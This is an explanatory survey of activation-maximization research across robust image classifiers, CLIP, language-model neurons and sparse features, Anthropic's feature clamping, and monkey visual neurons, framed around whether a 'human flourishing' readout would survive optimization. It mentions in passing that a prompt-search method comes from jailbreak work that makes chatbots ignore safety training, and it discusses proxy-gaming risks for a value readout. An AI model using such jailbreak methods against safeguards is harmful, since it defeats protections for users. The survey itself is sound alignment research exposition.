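The adversary attacks the current weights at every update, and the altered photograph keeps its original label. Both differ from Nguyen and colleagues' retraining on fooling images.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained two ResNet-50s this way with $\varepsilon = 3$, one on ImageNet and one on a simplified version with some of the categories merged into nine groups such as "dog" and "insect". The largest change this $\varepsilon$ allows, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an image, is about 0.008 per number, close to the size of the changes that had fooled AlexNet.

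| Network | Correct on photographs | Correct on photographs altered within $\varepsilon = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 57.9% | 35.2% |
| Nine groups, ordinary training | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Nine groups, adversarial training | 92.4% | 81.9% |

Adversarial changes within the training radius still made the robust network misclassify about two in five of the ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly.

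### Maximizing single features

The team then maximized individual neurons in the second-to-last layer, whose activations the final layer combines to choose a category. Each search started from a random photograph or from noise, with no penalties or random transformations. The limit on how far the image could move was 1,000, over 300 times the training radius, but it had no effect because each search took only 200 steps of length 1.

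In the robust network, maximizing a given neuron produced the same recognizable concept from every starting image, including noise, and the test photographs that activated the neuron most also showed that concept. In the ordinary network, the search raised the activation just as easily, but the result often still looked like the starting image or contained abstract patterns. Adding random shifts and rotations to the search improved the results for VGG, an older design known for unusually clear pictures, but the robust network's results were still much better.

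Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether two images that look different can produce nearly the same activations across the whole layer. In the ordinary network, they could easily match one photograph's activations by slightly altering an unrelated photograph. In the robust network, the activations stayed far apart until the change was much larger than 3, and by then the altered image resembled the photograph it was matching. The altered image also came to resemble its target when the target was a photograph from a category outside the training set or a structured random pattern.

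Engstrom's team offers only the images as evidence that they are recognizable. Many were made for neurons picked at random, but nobody rated them. A 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues partly fills that gap, since synthetic images helped its participants more when they came from a robust network. Engstrom's team also didn't compare the activations its images reached with those of the most strongly activating photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues ran searches on a robust ResNet-50, a few photographs produced higher activations than the synthetic images, so maximization in a robust network may reach less extreme activations.

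### Generating pictures from category scores

The same group at MIT also maximized the category outputs. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) started each picture from a blurry random image, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the category. They then took 60 gradient steps towards that category, with a total change of at most 40. Gradient ascent always gives the same result from the same start, so the pictures varied only because their starting images did. The starting images also contained a hint of the category's usual colours and layout, which is a mild prior.

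They scored the pictures with two standard measures based on a separate classifier. The Inception Score is high when that classifier labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across the set. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance measures how far the separate classifier's activations on the generated pictures differ, as a set, from its activations on real ones, so lower is better. BigGAN did much better on this measure, scoring 7.4 against the robust classifier's 36.0. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, the robust classifier's Inception Score was 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.2.

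Santurkar and colleagues explain the high Inception Score by saying that their pictures are "essentially adversarial examples", which tend to transfer to other networks and so would make the scoring classifier confident. The score is therefore weak evidence that the pictures are realistic. It is also weak evidence of variety within a category, because the team guaranteed varied labels by generating equal numbers of pictures for every category. The pictures are recognizable, but the second measure suggests that as a set they are quite unlike photographs.

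The network used to generate the pictures classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Evidently, a readout can be a mediocre detector of a concept and still produce images that look like the concept when it is maximized.

### Why only visible changes raise the readout

A linear classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Small changes to many inputs add up here too, so an adversary who can change every input by up to $\varepsilon$ can shift the sum towards the wrong label by $\varepsilon$ times the total absolute value of the weights. Adversarial training in effect penalizes each unit of weight by $\varepsilon$, so a weight stays nonzero only if its input is informative enough to outweigh the penalty.

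The invented readout described earlier had 10,000 nuisance inputs unrelated to the concept. In a more realistic version, each of them is slightly informative. Suppose each of these faint inputs averages 0.03 on pictures of peppers and −0.03 on other pictures, while the concept input averages 2 and −2, all independent with standard deviation 1. A single faint input classifies pictures barely better than chance, but the sum of all 10,000 classifies 99.9% correctly, compared with 97.7% for the concept input alone. The best combination of all the inputs reaches 99.98%, so ordinary training will put weight on the faint inputs.

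If an adversary moves every input by 0.05, the faint inputs average −0.02 on peppers, so any weight on them does harm. The concept input still averages 1.95. The best weights for the classifier are then zero on all 10,000 faint inputs. With those weights at zero, maximizing the output changes only the concept input, but accuracy on unaltered pictures falls from 99.98% to 97.7%.

An input keeps its weight if its signal is large enough compared with $\varepsilon$, whether or not it belongs to the concept, so a conspicuous background that usually accompanies the object keeps its weight too. Santurkar's team trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras, with an adversary who could change each pixel by a limited amount, and then used it to turn zebras into horses. The classifier had apparently learned to associate horses with blue sky, and the translations failed. The team expects richer training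 sets to fix such problems, which seems plausible for horses if the data contain enough of them without blue sky.

A real network has no fixed list of weighted inputs, so the argument has to be about gradients. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on the idea that natural images fill only a thin surface in the space of possible pixel settings. If a network is less sensitive to changes that leave this surface than to changes along it, its gradient lies nearly along the surface, and each step of a search turns one plausible image into another. They prove a version of this, show that an ideal classifier would have this lower sensitivity to changes off the surface, and find that networks with more of this property have gradients closer to those of generative models. An earlier paper, *On the human-recognizability phenomenon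 of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021), attributes recognizable changes to a smooth response combined with category boundaries shaped partly by adversarial training. The two explanations seem compatible.

*EasyRobust* (2025), a paper on a software toolkit for robust networks, notes that the filters of these networks largely suppress fine detail, which suggests that the networks rely more on structure and shape.

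How much accuracy a network loses depends on the radius used in training. Srinivas and Bordt distinguish weak robustness, a middle regime that matches the ideal classifier, and excessive robustness, with different effects on accuracy and on how natural the gradients look. *MAGIC* (2022) used a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a small radius, that kept high accuracy and could still generate images. So the 18 points of accuracy that Engstrom's ImageNet network lost are probably more than a recognizable maximum requires.

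### Outside the training radius

A weighted sum has the same weights everywhere, so removing the faint ones near the photographs also removes them at the maximum. This may not hold for a network with many layers. Adversarial training controls the network's behaviour only within a distance of 3 from the training photographs. If pixel values in photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.25, two unrelated photographs are roughly 140 apart. The controlled regions are tiny by comparison, and a search for a maximum leaves them after a few steps.

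Results outside the training radius were encouraging. Santurkar's pictures lay up to 13 times that radius from their starting images. On the nine-group network, the team also allowed changes of up to 300 over 500 steps, about 85 times the radius, and the results still resembled the target group. Engstrom and colleagues describe the effect of robust training as global, but their evidence covers only the regions their searches reached, and those searches used the same kind of gradient steps as the training adversary.

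Other researchers looked for failures, starting with a well-known digit classifier that had been adversarially trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports that it was easy to find unrecognizable images that this classifier labelled as digits with high certainty, as it had been for the networks of 2014. Robustness to one kind of change also needn't carry over to another. The classifier's training had limited the change to each pixel, and when an attacker instead limited the total length of the change, or the number of pixels changed, the classifier was as easy to fool as an undefended one.

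*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search for images that differ from a reference image as much as possible while keeping a unit's response about the same. Participants sorted the resulting images into 12 categories. They recognized images made with a robust network significantly more often than images made with an ordinary one, and so, for the most part, did other networks. This method is useful because it tests a wide range of inputs that produce a similar response, whereas a maximum is only one input.

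Reznik and Sipper (2026), *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, optimized images to make pairs of classifiers disagree, then asked 60 people to choose between two categories for each image. Seventeen robust classifiers that were not used to make the images agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%. The robust networks did capture some of what people see, but optimization could still find many images on which they and people disagree.

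Byrnes's proposal faces a more basic obstacle. Adversarial training needs a set of changes that everyone knows don't affect the right answer. Faint changes to the pixels are an obvious choice for photographs, because a slightly altered pepper is still a pepper. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for plans and human flourishing. A plan to vaccinate a city could be very close on most measures to the same plan with one ingredient changed, and a network trained to treat the two alike would be dangerous.

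### A classifier that looks at several resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to make classifiers robust without adversarial training. Their account of the problem is close to the alignment argument. A classifier and a person can agree on nearly every image and still disagree on some, and an attacker who searches for those disagreements will find them. The paper cites Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

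Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier takes in four copies of each image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels on a side, each with random noise and small random shifts. They got the idea partly from the small, constant movements of the human eye. The classifier also combines predictions from the network's inner layers, because they had found that when an attack makes the final layer classify a picture of a dog as a car, most earlier layers still classify it as a dog. Their method for combining these predictions, CrossMax, rescales the scores and then takes something like the third-highest score for each category, so that one or two fooled layers can't decide the outcome.

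To see the maxima, they started from a plain grey image and took 400 gradient steps towards a category in CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories. An ordinary network produced noise, and the best adversarially trained network of the time produced suggestive patterns that weren't really pictures. The new classifier produced recognizable apples and girls, and the team printed four examples for every category to show that it hadn't picked the good ones. The other two networks also classified its apple as an apple, but the images made with those two were classified as intended only by the networks they came from. Starting from real photographs, the search turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and spiky.

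They also reported that the classifier resisted attacks about as well as the best adversarially trained networks. Under attacks that changed each pixel by at most 8/255, its accuracy was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They hypothesized that, in general, a model whose attacks look meaningful to people will also be robust.

This claim did not hold up well. A first re-evaluation put accuracy under attack near zero, but its code measured each round of changes from the result of the previous round, so the changes could grow to 20 times the limit. Fort (2025) documented the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. In the corrected version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), accuracy under attack still fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10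 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

The defence had mostly made its weaknesses hard for gradient searches to find. Its random noise and voting rule make the score vary so much between neighbouring images that the gradient is a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues replaced the voting rule with a plain average, attacked that version while averaging the gradient over many random draws, and used the resulting images against the original. They worked from the public code because the strongest models weren't available. Fort measured a preliminary figure above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version, which is better than 14% but far below 48%.

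Fort also objects to the field counting some correctly limited attacks as successes, because they changed what people saw as well. At a lecture, most of the audience agreed with the classifier that an altered house was a road and an altered sea was a mountain, though the test used only two images and a short list of possible answers. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own attack images made sense to a person and others didn't.

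A plain search on this classifier ends in a convincing apple, but a better search finds misclassified images that differ from ordinary photographs by only a few shades. Earlier work on another defence had found the same combination. So a recognizable maximum does not show that a readout never gives high scores to the wrong inputs, and it may even be a sign that the search was too weak to find them. This matters for the alignment argument, since an engineer might wrongly approve a "human flourishing" readout because its maximum looked lovely.

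### Ordinary networks, drawn at many resolutions

The multi-resolution idea turned out to work without any special classifier. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used ordinary CLIP models, whose readout is the similarity between an image and a caption. They write the image as a sum of pictures of every size from 1×1 to 224×224, all stretched to full size:

$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \tanh\left( \sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r) \right)$

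The function $\tanh$ keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search changes all the component pictures $P_r$ together for 100 steps, with random shifts and added noise. Given a caption about a volcanic eruption in Iceland, it takes seconds to produce a landscape with a plume, without a generator. Changing the pixels directly produces noise. Random shifts and averaging over three CLIP models bring out some structure, and adding the many resolutions makes the picture coherent. The finished images have the same balance of low and high spatial frequencies as photographs.

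Building the image as a sum of components of different sizes makes broad changes happen faster than fine ones. The 1×1 component is a single colour that fills the frame, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients of all 50,176 pixels. If those gradients are equal and positive, one step through this component brightens each pixel 50,176 times as much as a step through the finest component would. For a component with 2×2-pixel blocks, the factor is 4. If the pixel gradients cancel in a checkerboard pattern, their sum is zero and the 1×1 component doesn't change.

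This is the same trick as taking Fourier steps, and Fort and Whitaker call it a "multi-resolution prior". It contains nothing learned from photographs, so the volcano must come from CLIP. That makes it better evidence about the network than a picture from a trained generator. But like Fourier steps, it doesn't change the readout, so the static still matches the caption as well as before. Fort and Whitaker explain that a given CLIP output corresponds to a whole region of images, including both meaningful pictures and noise, and their method chooses among them. They don't report whether the volcano scores higher than the static, and they have no full theory of why the method works. They conclude that all classifiers contain the seeds of an image generator, but some CLIP models produced particularly poor images, and they couldn't find out why.

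Robust training improves the images beyond what a better search can achieve. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), searches that averaged over 32 altered views of the image gave interpretable pictures even from an ordinary CLIP model, but robust CLIP models gave better ones with much less fine noise. The main tests left out the averaging, on the grounds that a readout averaged over many views is no longer the one people use.

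CLIP also has a problem that neither remedy fixes. When Fort and Whitaker optimize an image to match "volcano", the image tends to spell out the word, because CLIP matches captions to written words as well as to things. The lettering is large and legible, and it survives shifts and noise. They prevent it by subtracting a multiple of the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", a correction that someone had to look at the images to think of.

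## Language models: text and internal activations pushed to extremes

An image optimized to match "volcano" in CLIP can score higher by containing the written word. A language model takes only text as input, and words are much harder to optimize than pixels. Researchers had little success with activation maximization on large language models until 2024. They can also set a feature inside the model to an extreme value without a search, but the results go wrong in a different way.

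### Why text has no small step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000. It then replaces each token with a long list of numbers, the token's embedding. An image search can make a pixel slightly redder, but a text search has to replace whole tokens, because no token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". With 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{56}$ prompts of 12 tokens, which is too many to try, and changing a single token of one prompt gives 600,000 alternatives.

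The model responds smoothly to changes in the embeddings, so a gradient still exists. If $g$ is the gradient of the readout with respect to the embedding at one position, replacing token $i$ with token $j$ should change the readout by roughly

$g \cdot (e_j - e_i)$,

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the two embeddings. The estimate is reliable for tiny movements, and swapping one token for another is never tiny. A search can therefore follow the gradient through mixtures that correspond to no real token and hope to end near one. Or it can make real swaps and use the estimate only to decide which ones to try.

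### Blending words

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, used gradient-based activation maximization on a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. Half of the model predicted the next word of a caption, and the other half predicted visual features of the scene. Adjusting the embeddings freely did not work, because the optimized embeddings had an average similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction.

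The version that worked feeds the model a weighted blend of words at each position. The search keeps a score for every word at every position, adds random noise, and converts each position's scores into weights that sum to one. Before the conversion, it divides the scores by a temperature, which controls how mixed the blend is. Without the noise, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 at a temperature of 0.1. The search starts at a high temperature and lowers it slowly until each position holds practically one word.

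The resulting five-word phrases activated their neurons more than the best phrases in the captions did. Poerner and colleagues printed the two side by side with their activations (in brackets here). The misspellings come from the model's dictionary.

| Neuron | Best phrase in the captions | Optimized phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Visual half, no. 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers (48.4) | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas (64.5) |
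| Visual half, no. 1006 | goalie outfit throwing a ball (65.0) | footplate goalie pitchers racecourse bat (75.3) |
| Language half, "race" | finish line at a horse (9.5) | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they (13.3) |
| Language half, "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an (13.3) | campbell lawn raincoat under an (17.5) |

The optimized phrases are no longer grammatical English, but they mostly stay on the same subject. For the food neuron, the search replaced "a" and "and" with more food words. The visual half of the model apparently ignores such words, which the caption examples didn't show because captions are grammatical. In the language half, "under an" survived because predicting "umbrella" depends on the words just before it. The "race" neuron also responds to motorcycles, although its best caption phrase mentioned only a horse. Like the scattered pepper segments, the optimized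 phrases contain many parts of the concept without their usual arrangement.

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried the same technique on BERT, a much more complex language model. They started each search from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that most activated the neuron, so at least matching the starting activation should have been easy. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570 while the sentence turned into gibberish. Many other runs never got back to their starting activation, and even searches that could change only one word sometimes failed.

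Bäuerle and Wexler looked at individual failures to find their causes. In one sentence, "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but the search gave it a very low weight early on. As the temperature fell, the search could choose only among the fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the most similar embeddings, and a gradient is little help in finding such an isolated peak. The blending technique could recover much of a sentence from the activations of a whole early layer, sometimes with a near-synonym such as "venues" for "sites", so it had no basic flaw.

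Maximizing a neuron's activation may fail to produce a concept partly because the neuron does not represent a single concept. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons Using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel and colleagues (2023) synthesized one-word inputs for a random tenth of 9,216 BERT neurons and concluded that single neurons do not represent clear-cut units such as words.

### Activation against fluency

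Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, got activation maximization to work on Pythia-12B, an openly available language model. They searched by swapping real tokens, adapting an existing method for finding prompts that make chatbots ignore their safety training. They expected that maximizing activation alone would produce gibberish, so they also measured fluency by how well Pythia could predict the text. Their measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step. It is typically about 40 for 12-token pieces of a standard training corpus, and they count anything up to about 400 as reasonably natural.

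For a prompt $t$ with readout $f(t)$, the search maximizes

$f(t) - \lambda \log(\text{perplexity of } t)$.

Increasing $\lambda$ pushes the search away from gibberish and toward fluent text. The best value differs from unit to unit, so the search uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10.

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each position in each prompt, use the gradient estimate to list the 512 most promising tokens.
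3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy swap one token for a listed one.
4. Run all 256 copies through the model. For each $\lambda$, keep the copy that scores best under that $\lambda$, whichever prompt it came from.
5. Repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all prompts but one and continue from that one, which helps the search leave dead ends.

The result is a frontier of prompts along which higher activation always means lower fluency. Here are five points on the frontier for one neuron in layer 17.

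| Activation | Perplexity | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 30 | STV is the best format on TV, the radio and |
| 2.10 | 49 | OPLE TODAY is the newest hit on TV, streaming online and |
| 3.03 | 94 | Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or |
| 3.18 | 148 | Museum™ is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or |
| 3.62 | 7,854 | UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA |

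A readable prompt gets 88% of the highest activation, and getting the remaining 12% multiplies the perplexity by about 50. The last prompt is ungrammatical but still names two American television networks. On other frontiers, readable prompts fall much further short of the highest activation. For a neuron in layer 2, the best prompt with a perplexity below 100 reached an activation of 2.6, while the best overall reached 6.7 with a perplexity above 150,000. Fel and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in images, where natural-looking pictures scored less than half as high.

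The search also takes obvious shortcuts. When Thompson and colleagues looked for prompts after which Pythia would predict "dog", the search often just repeated "dog" several times, so they banned the word, much as Fort and Whitaker had to subtract lettering from their volcano image. The most fluent prompt on the new frontier, "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a", didn't quite make "dog" the most likely next word. A less fluent prompt further along, "canine not running is shown by 1. >The", did.

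They looked more closely at a neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases like "for example", running the search 60 times and comparing the results with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of ordinary text. At a perplexity of about 55, the optimized prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the dataset examples did. Some combined several triggers, as in "(ie example, if", and others contained misspellings such as "exmaple" that a person scanning a dataset would rarely come across. The strongest prompt, at 10.2, was jumbled text ending in "example,". The best activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 between runs, so a single search is a poor guide to where the maximum lies.

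Contrary to what the alignment argument implies, this neuron's concept was clearer at the extreme than in the middle of its range. Many unrelated prompts could push its activation up to about 5, but nearly all the prompts that pushed it above 5 contained an example-related phrase. A neuron in layer 3, however, responded to list numbers, to "depending" and to words like "modules" even at its highest activations.

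Thompson's team also tried random directions, 50 in each of seven layers. When the search could use any prompt, the optimized prompts activated these directions more strongly than the best of 100 million tokens of ordinary text. But the ordinary text did slightly better when the team considered only optimized prompts with a natural perplexity.

### Sparse features beyond the dataset maximum

Sparse autoencoder features should be fairer targets than neurons because they are less often mixtures. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, ran the same search on features of two small models, GPT-2 and Gemma. The first feature they picked, which responds to text about legalization, gave a mostly readable prompt that activated it more than anything in a dataset of three million tokens. (That is a small dataset, so beating it is not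 hard.) Most prompts matched what the dataset examples suggested. Some were less tidy:

- The strongest prompts for a "quite" feature mostly repeated the word "quite".
- For a feature that they had labelled "something is prohibited", the prompts were mainly about meetings, and they decided that the label was probably wrong.
- One prompt for a feature that detects repetition included "shenan", a fragment that was not repeated. They suspected that the search had picked it for its effect on the model's next-word prediction.

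*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such a search can push activations beyond those on natural text. On about 100 features of the model Gemma 2 2B, prompts from Thompson's search averaged 3.1 times the feature's highest activation in a training corpus. Two improved versions, in which other language models periodically rewrote the prompts, averaged 3.6 and 3.8 times. GPT-4o, which saw a description of the feature and its top examples but had no gradients, reached only 0.45 times.

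These ratios need some caution because Graham and colleagues kept prompts with perplexities from 20 to about 8,000, and the upper part of that range is far above what Thompson's team considered natural. A few corpus examples also scored up to 35 times the supposed corpus maximum, so that maximum is an unreliable denominator for some features. Still, the optimized prompts activated about 95% of the features more strongly than the corpus examples did, and some of the prompts corrected misleading labels. The corpus examples for one feature suggested recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more.

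Graham's team also provides the clearest case of a readout rising without its intended topic. In a story about a young politician's healthcare plan, experts "found it to be" either rash or sound, and the search could rewrite one earlier sentence to make "rash" more likely than "sound". It produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." This made "rash" more likely in the sense of a skin condition, but the researchers had meant "reckless", and the readout measured only the word. In a sample of 20 stories, only one of the search's solutions exploited a double meaning, while eight inserted the target word. When GPT-4o rewrote the candidates, the target word appeared in only two.

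In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested whether prompts optimized to activate a feature strongly still showed the feature's pattern. They first improved the search by starting it from text the model had generated, keeping several separate groups of prompts, and mixing gradient-guided token swaps with swaps to which the model assigned high probability. This beat the older token-swapping method on 70% of 486 features in Gemma 2 2B. Three raters then scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious match with the dataset examples).

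Prompts with higher activations got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.65. Prompts whose activations exceeded the dataset maximum were overwhelmingly recognizable, even when they came from a search with no fluency penalty, which usually produces gibberish. Adding a penalty did not noticeably improve the ratings. This is substantial evidence against the claim that text at the maximum has usually lost its concept.

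The raters saw the researchers' explanation of each feature next to the prompt, so they knew what to look for, and one of them was an author of the paper. The main comparison ranked each prompt against the top 15 dataset examples, so a prompt that activated the feature slightly more than those examples counted the same as one that reached three times the maximum. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the pattern fades at higher activations.

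Maximizing two features at once produced some odd compromises. Adding the two activations would let one feature dominate, as happened with pairs of image units in 2016. Shabalin's and Cardoso's teams instead used

$(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1})^{10}$.

The formula strongly favours balanced activations, since 10 and 0 give 10 while 5 and 5 give 5,120. Cardoso and colleagues combined a feature about Marvel films with one about magnets and got a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man*. Not every pair could be combined. Shabalin's team could activate a Wonder Woman feature and the legalization feature on the same token only by almost removing the fluency penalty, and neither feature reached its maximum.

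### Setting a feature by hand

A prompt that activates a chosen feature can also be used to control a model. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) uses gradient-guided prompt search to control a model's persona, targeting either ordinary directions or sparse features. A more direct method, called clamping or steering, leaves the prompt unchanged and overwrites the feature's value while the model runs.

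Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did this in May 2024 with a sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Suppose $x$ is the layer's activation at some token, $f$ the feature's current value and $d$ its direction. To clamp the feature to a value $c$, the researchers replace $x$ with

$x + (c - f)\,d$

at every token, leave everything else unchanged, and let the later layers continue from there.

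One of the autoencoder's 34 million features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's researchers clamped it to ten times its highest observed value on natural text, then asked the model about its physical form. The model normally answers that it has none, but with the feature clamped it answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic briefly gave the public access to a version with the feature turned up, which mentioned the bridge in its replies to almost any question. The sentences were fluent, and their topic matched the feature's label.

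Clamping other features also distorted the output in ways that fit their labels. A feature for code errors made the model report a bug in bug-free code. A feature for addition made it treat a different task as addition. When a feature for slurs and hatred was clamped to a high value, the model alternated between using slurs and condemning itself for using them.

In a follow-up study that October, Anthropic steered 29 features related to social bias in the same model and measured how steering strength affected its answers to general-knowledge, biomedical, and bias questions. Accuracy on the knowledge questions barely changed between minus five and plus five times the natural maximum. Beyond that range it fell, and strong enough steering could make the model unusable. Even within that range, steering could have effects that a feature's label didn't describe. For example, a feature for gender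 bias also changed the model's measured age bias.

Ten times the bridge feature's maximum is outside the range in which competence held up, but the conversation still sounded fine. The two results are compatible because they concern different features and because a chatbot can discuss a bridge fluently while getting more exam questions wrong.

A hypothetical example suggests why a model loses competence before it loses the topic. Most language models rescale a layer's activation to a standard length before each later computation. Suppose the rest of the activation at a token has length 100, and the feature at its natural maximum adds a perpendicular component of length 20.

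| Feature, as a multiple of its natural maximum | Total length | Share of its normal strength that everything else keeps after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 98% |
| 5 | 141 | 71% |
| 10 | 224 | 45% |
| 20 | 412 | 24% |

Steering adds the feature, so the feature cannot disappear, but the user's question, the grammar of the sentence so far and whatever else the model needs all get weaker. The numbers only illustrate the direction of this effect, because real features overlap and the later layers are not linear. Researchers compare steering methods by increasing the strength and plotting how often the output shows the intended behaviour against how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. This gives a frontier much like Thompson's.

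### What each kind of extreme loses

A clamped feature keeps its topic because clamping sets the feature directly, without needing an input that produces it. The later layers receive the feature's own direction and respond as if the text were full of bridges. An optimized prompt has to activate the feature through all the earlier layers and can do so by any route, so the search can arrive at "rash" through shingles. Even so, most optimized prompts kept the topic while losing grammar, including many that no person would write. Clear cases of a high readout with the topic missing are rare in these experiments, and several are explained by a wrong label or a word with two meanings. The searches were short and often got stuck, so they don't establish what a much stronger search would find.

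Searching over prompts is a closer comparison to Byrnes's plan than clamping is, because an AI choosing among plans also has to reach the concept through a particular plan. Clamping is closer to the self-deception he considered unlikely, in which the concept is fully active regardless of what is happening in the world. His engineers would change how much the AI values the pattern for "human flourishing" without changing how active the pattern is. The bridge-obsessed Claude is therefore a poor illustration of an AI that wants something too much. It talked about the bridge because the researchers held the feature high, and the model was not searching for ways to raise it.

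## Neurons in the visual cortex: images built to drive them hardest

Byrnes's plan is for an AI that learns somewhat as the brain does, so real neurons may be a better guide to it than the units of an image classifier. In 2019 three research groups published activation maximization experiments on living animals. They couldn't follow a gradient through the brain, because nobody knows the strengths of its connections. One group used a neuron's firing rate to decide which images to keep and alter. The other two built network models that predict how neurons respond to images, then searched for images with strong predicted responses.

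In a monkey, signals from the eyes reach the primary visual cortex (V1) first, where cells respond to simple things such as edges. The signals then pass through areas including V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where some cells respond mostly to faces, bodies or places.

### Evolving images with a monkey's own neurons

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues recorded from inferotemporal cortex (IT) in six macaque monkeys for *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019). They used the same kind of generator as the 2016 feature visualization study, a network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture.

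1. Start with 40 grey textures.
2. Show each one for a tenth of a second while the monkey holds its gaze on a point, and count how often the neuron fires.
3. Keep the codes of the ten best images, and make 30 new codes by mixing and mutating the codes that did well.
4. Repeat for up to 250 generations, which takes one to three hours.

They first tried the method on CaffeNet, where they could compare the results with over 1.4 million photographs. Most evolved images activated their unit more strongly than any photograph. For the "honeycomb" output, the evolved image scored about 1.4 times as high as the best photograph.

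In the monkeys, the response to the evolving images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. In 25 experiments, the site's strongest response to an evolved image differed significantly from its strongest response to a set of comparison pictures, and the evolved image drew the stronger response in 24 of these. The comparison sets were small, though. Some had 108 pictures and the largest had 2,550, so a monkey may well have seen things in its life that would have drawn a stronger response than the evolved image.

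The images had structure but were not good likenesses. Three separate searches on one neuron each produced a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Five of the ten photographs that most activated this neuron showed a monkey's head and torso. At a site that responded to monkey faces, the search produced a tan area with two large black dots side by side and a lighter area below. At another site, it produced a small black square. Ponce and colleagues describe the images as not lifelike and sometimes not identifiable as objects, but most showed one intact object with its parts in a definite arrangement, unlike the scattered pepper segments.

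One of the few sites that responded more to photographs than to evolved images fired most for pictures of an animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown. The evolved image looked a little like this person, and the response to the photographs was higher by only 3.7% of the site's maximum rate.

The evolved images also predicted how the neurons responded to photographs. The team used a late layer of AlexNet to find photographs that were similar to an evolved image, moderately similar, or very different, and showed them to the same neurons. Similar photographs produced stronger responses than the others, and the evolved images produced the strongest of all. For neurons that responded to faces, the most similar photographs were mostly of macaques and dogs. For neurons that responded to places, they included espresso makers and moving vans, which have long straight edges. Perhaps those neurons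 responded to edges, and researchers associated them with places because they had noticed the responses in photographs of places.

Ponce and colleagues suggest that IT neurons measure positions along certain axes, and that the evolved images lie further along those axes than anything an animal would normally see. If so, the images exaggerate whatever the neuron measures. That is closer to the neuron's response matching the concept in ordinary images and diverging from it at the extreme than to the concept being absent.

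Byrnes's concept would be a pattern across many neurons. The team also tried something similar in three monkeys, evolving images to raise the average response of an array of up to 32 recording sites. The average rose, as did the responses of 61% to 99.5% of the individual sites, depending on the monkey. In a monkey whose sites mostly responded to faces, the resulting images shared shapes with photographs of macaques and terriers.

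### Searching through a model of the neurons

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, modelled each recording site in V4 with the internal activity of AlexNet, then synthesized images that the model predicted would drive the site very hard. The images pushed the targeted sites beyond naturally occurring levels of activity. The researchers could also control sites somewhat independently, even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the scene, though they describe the method as not yet perfect.

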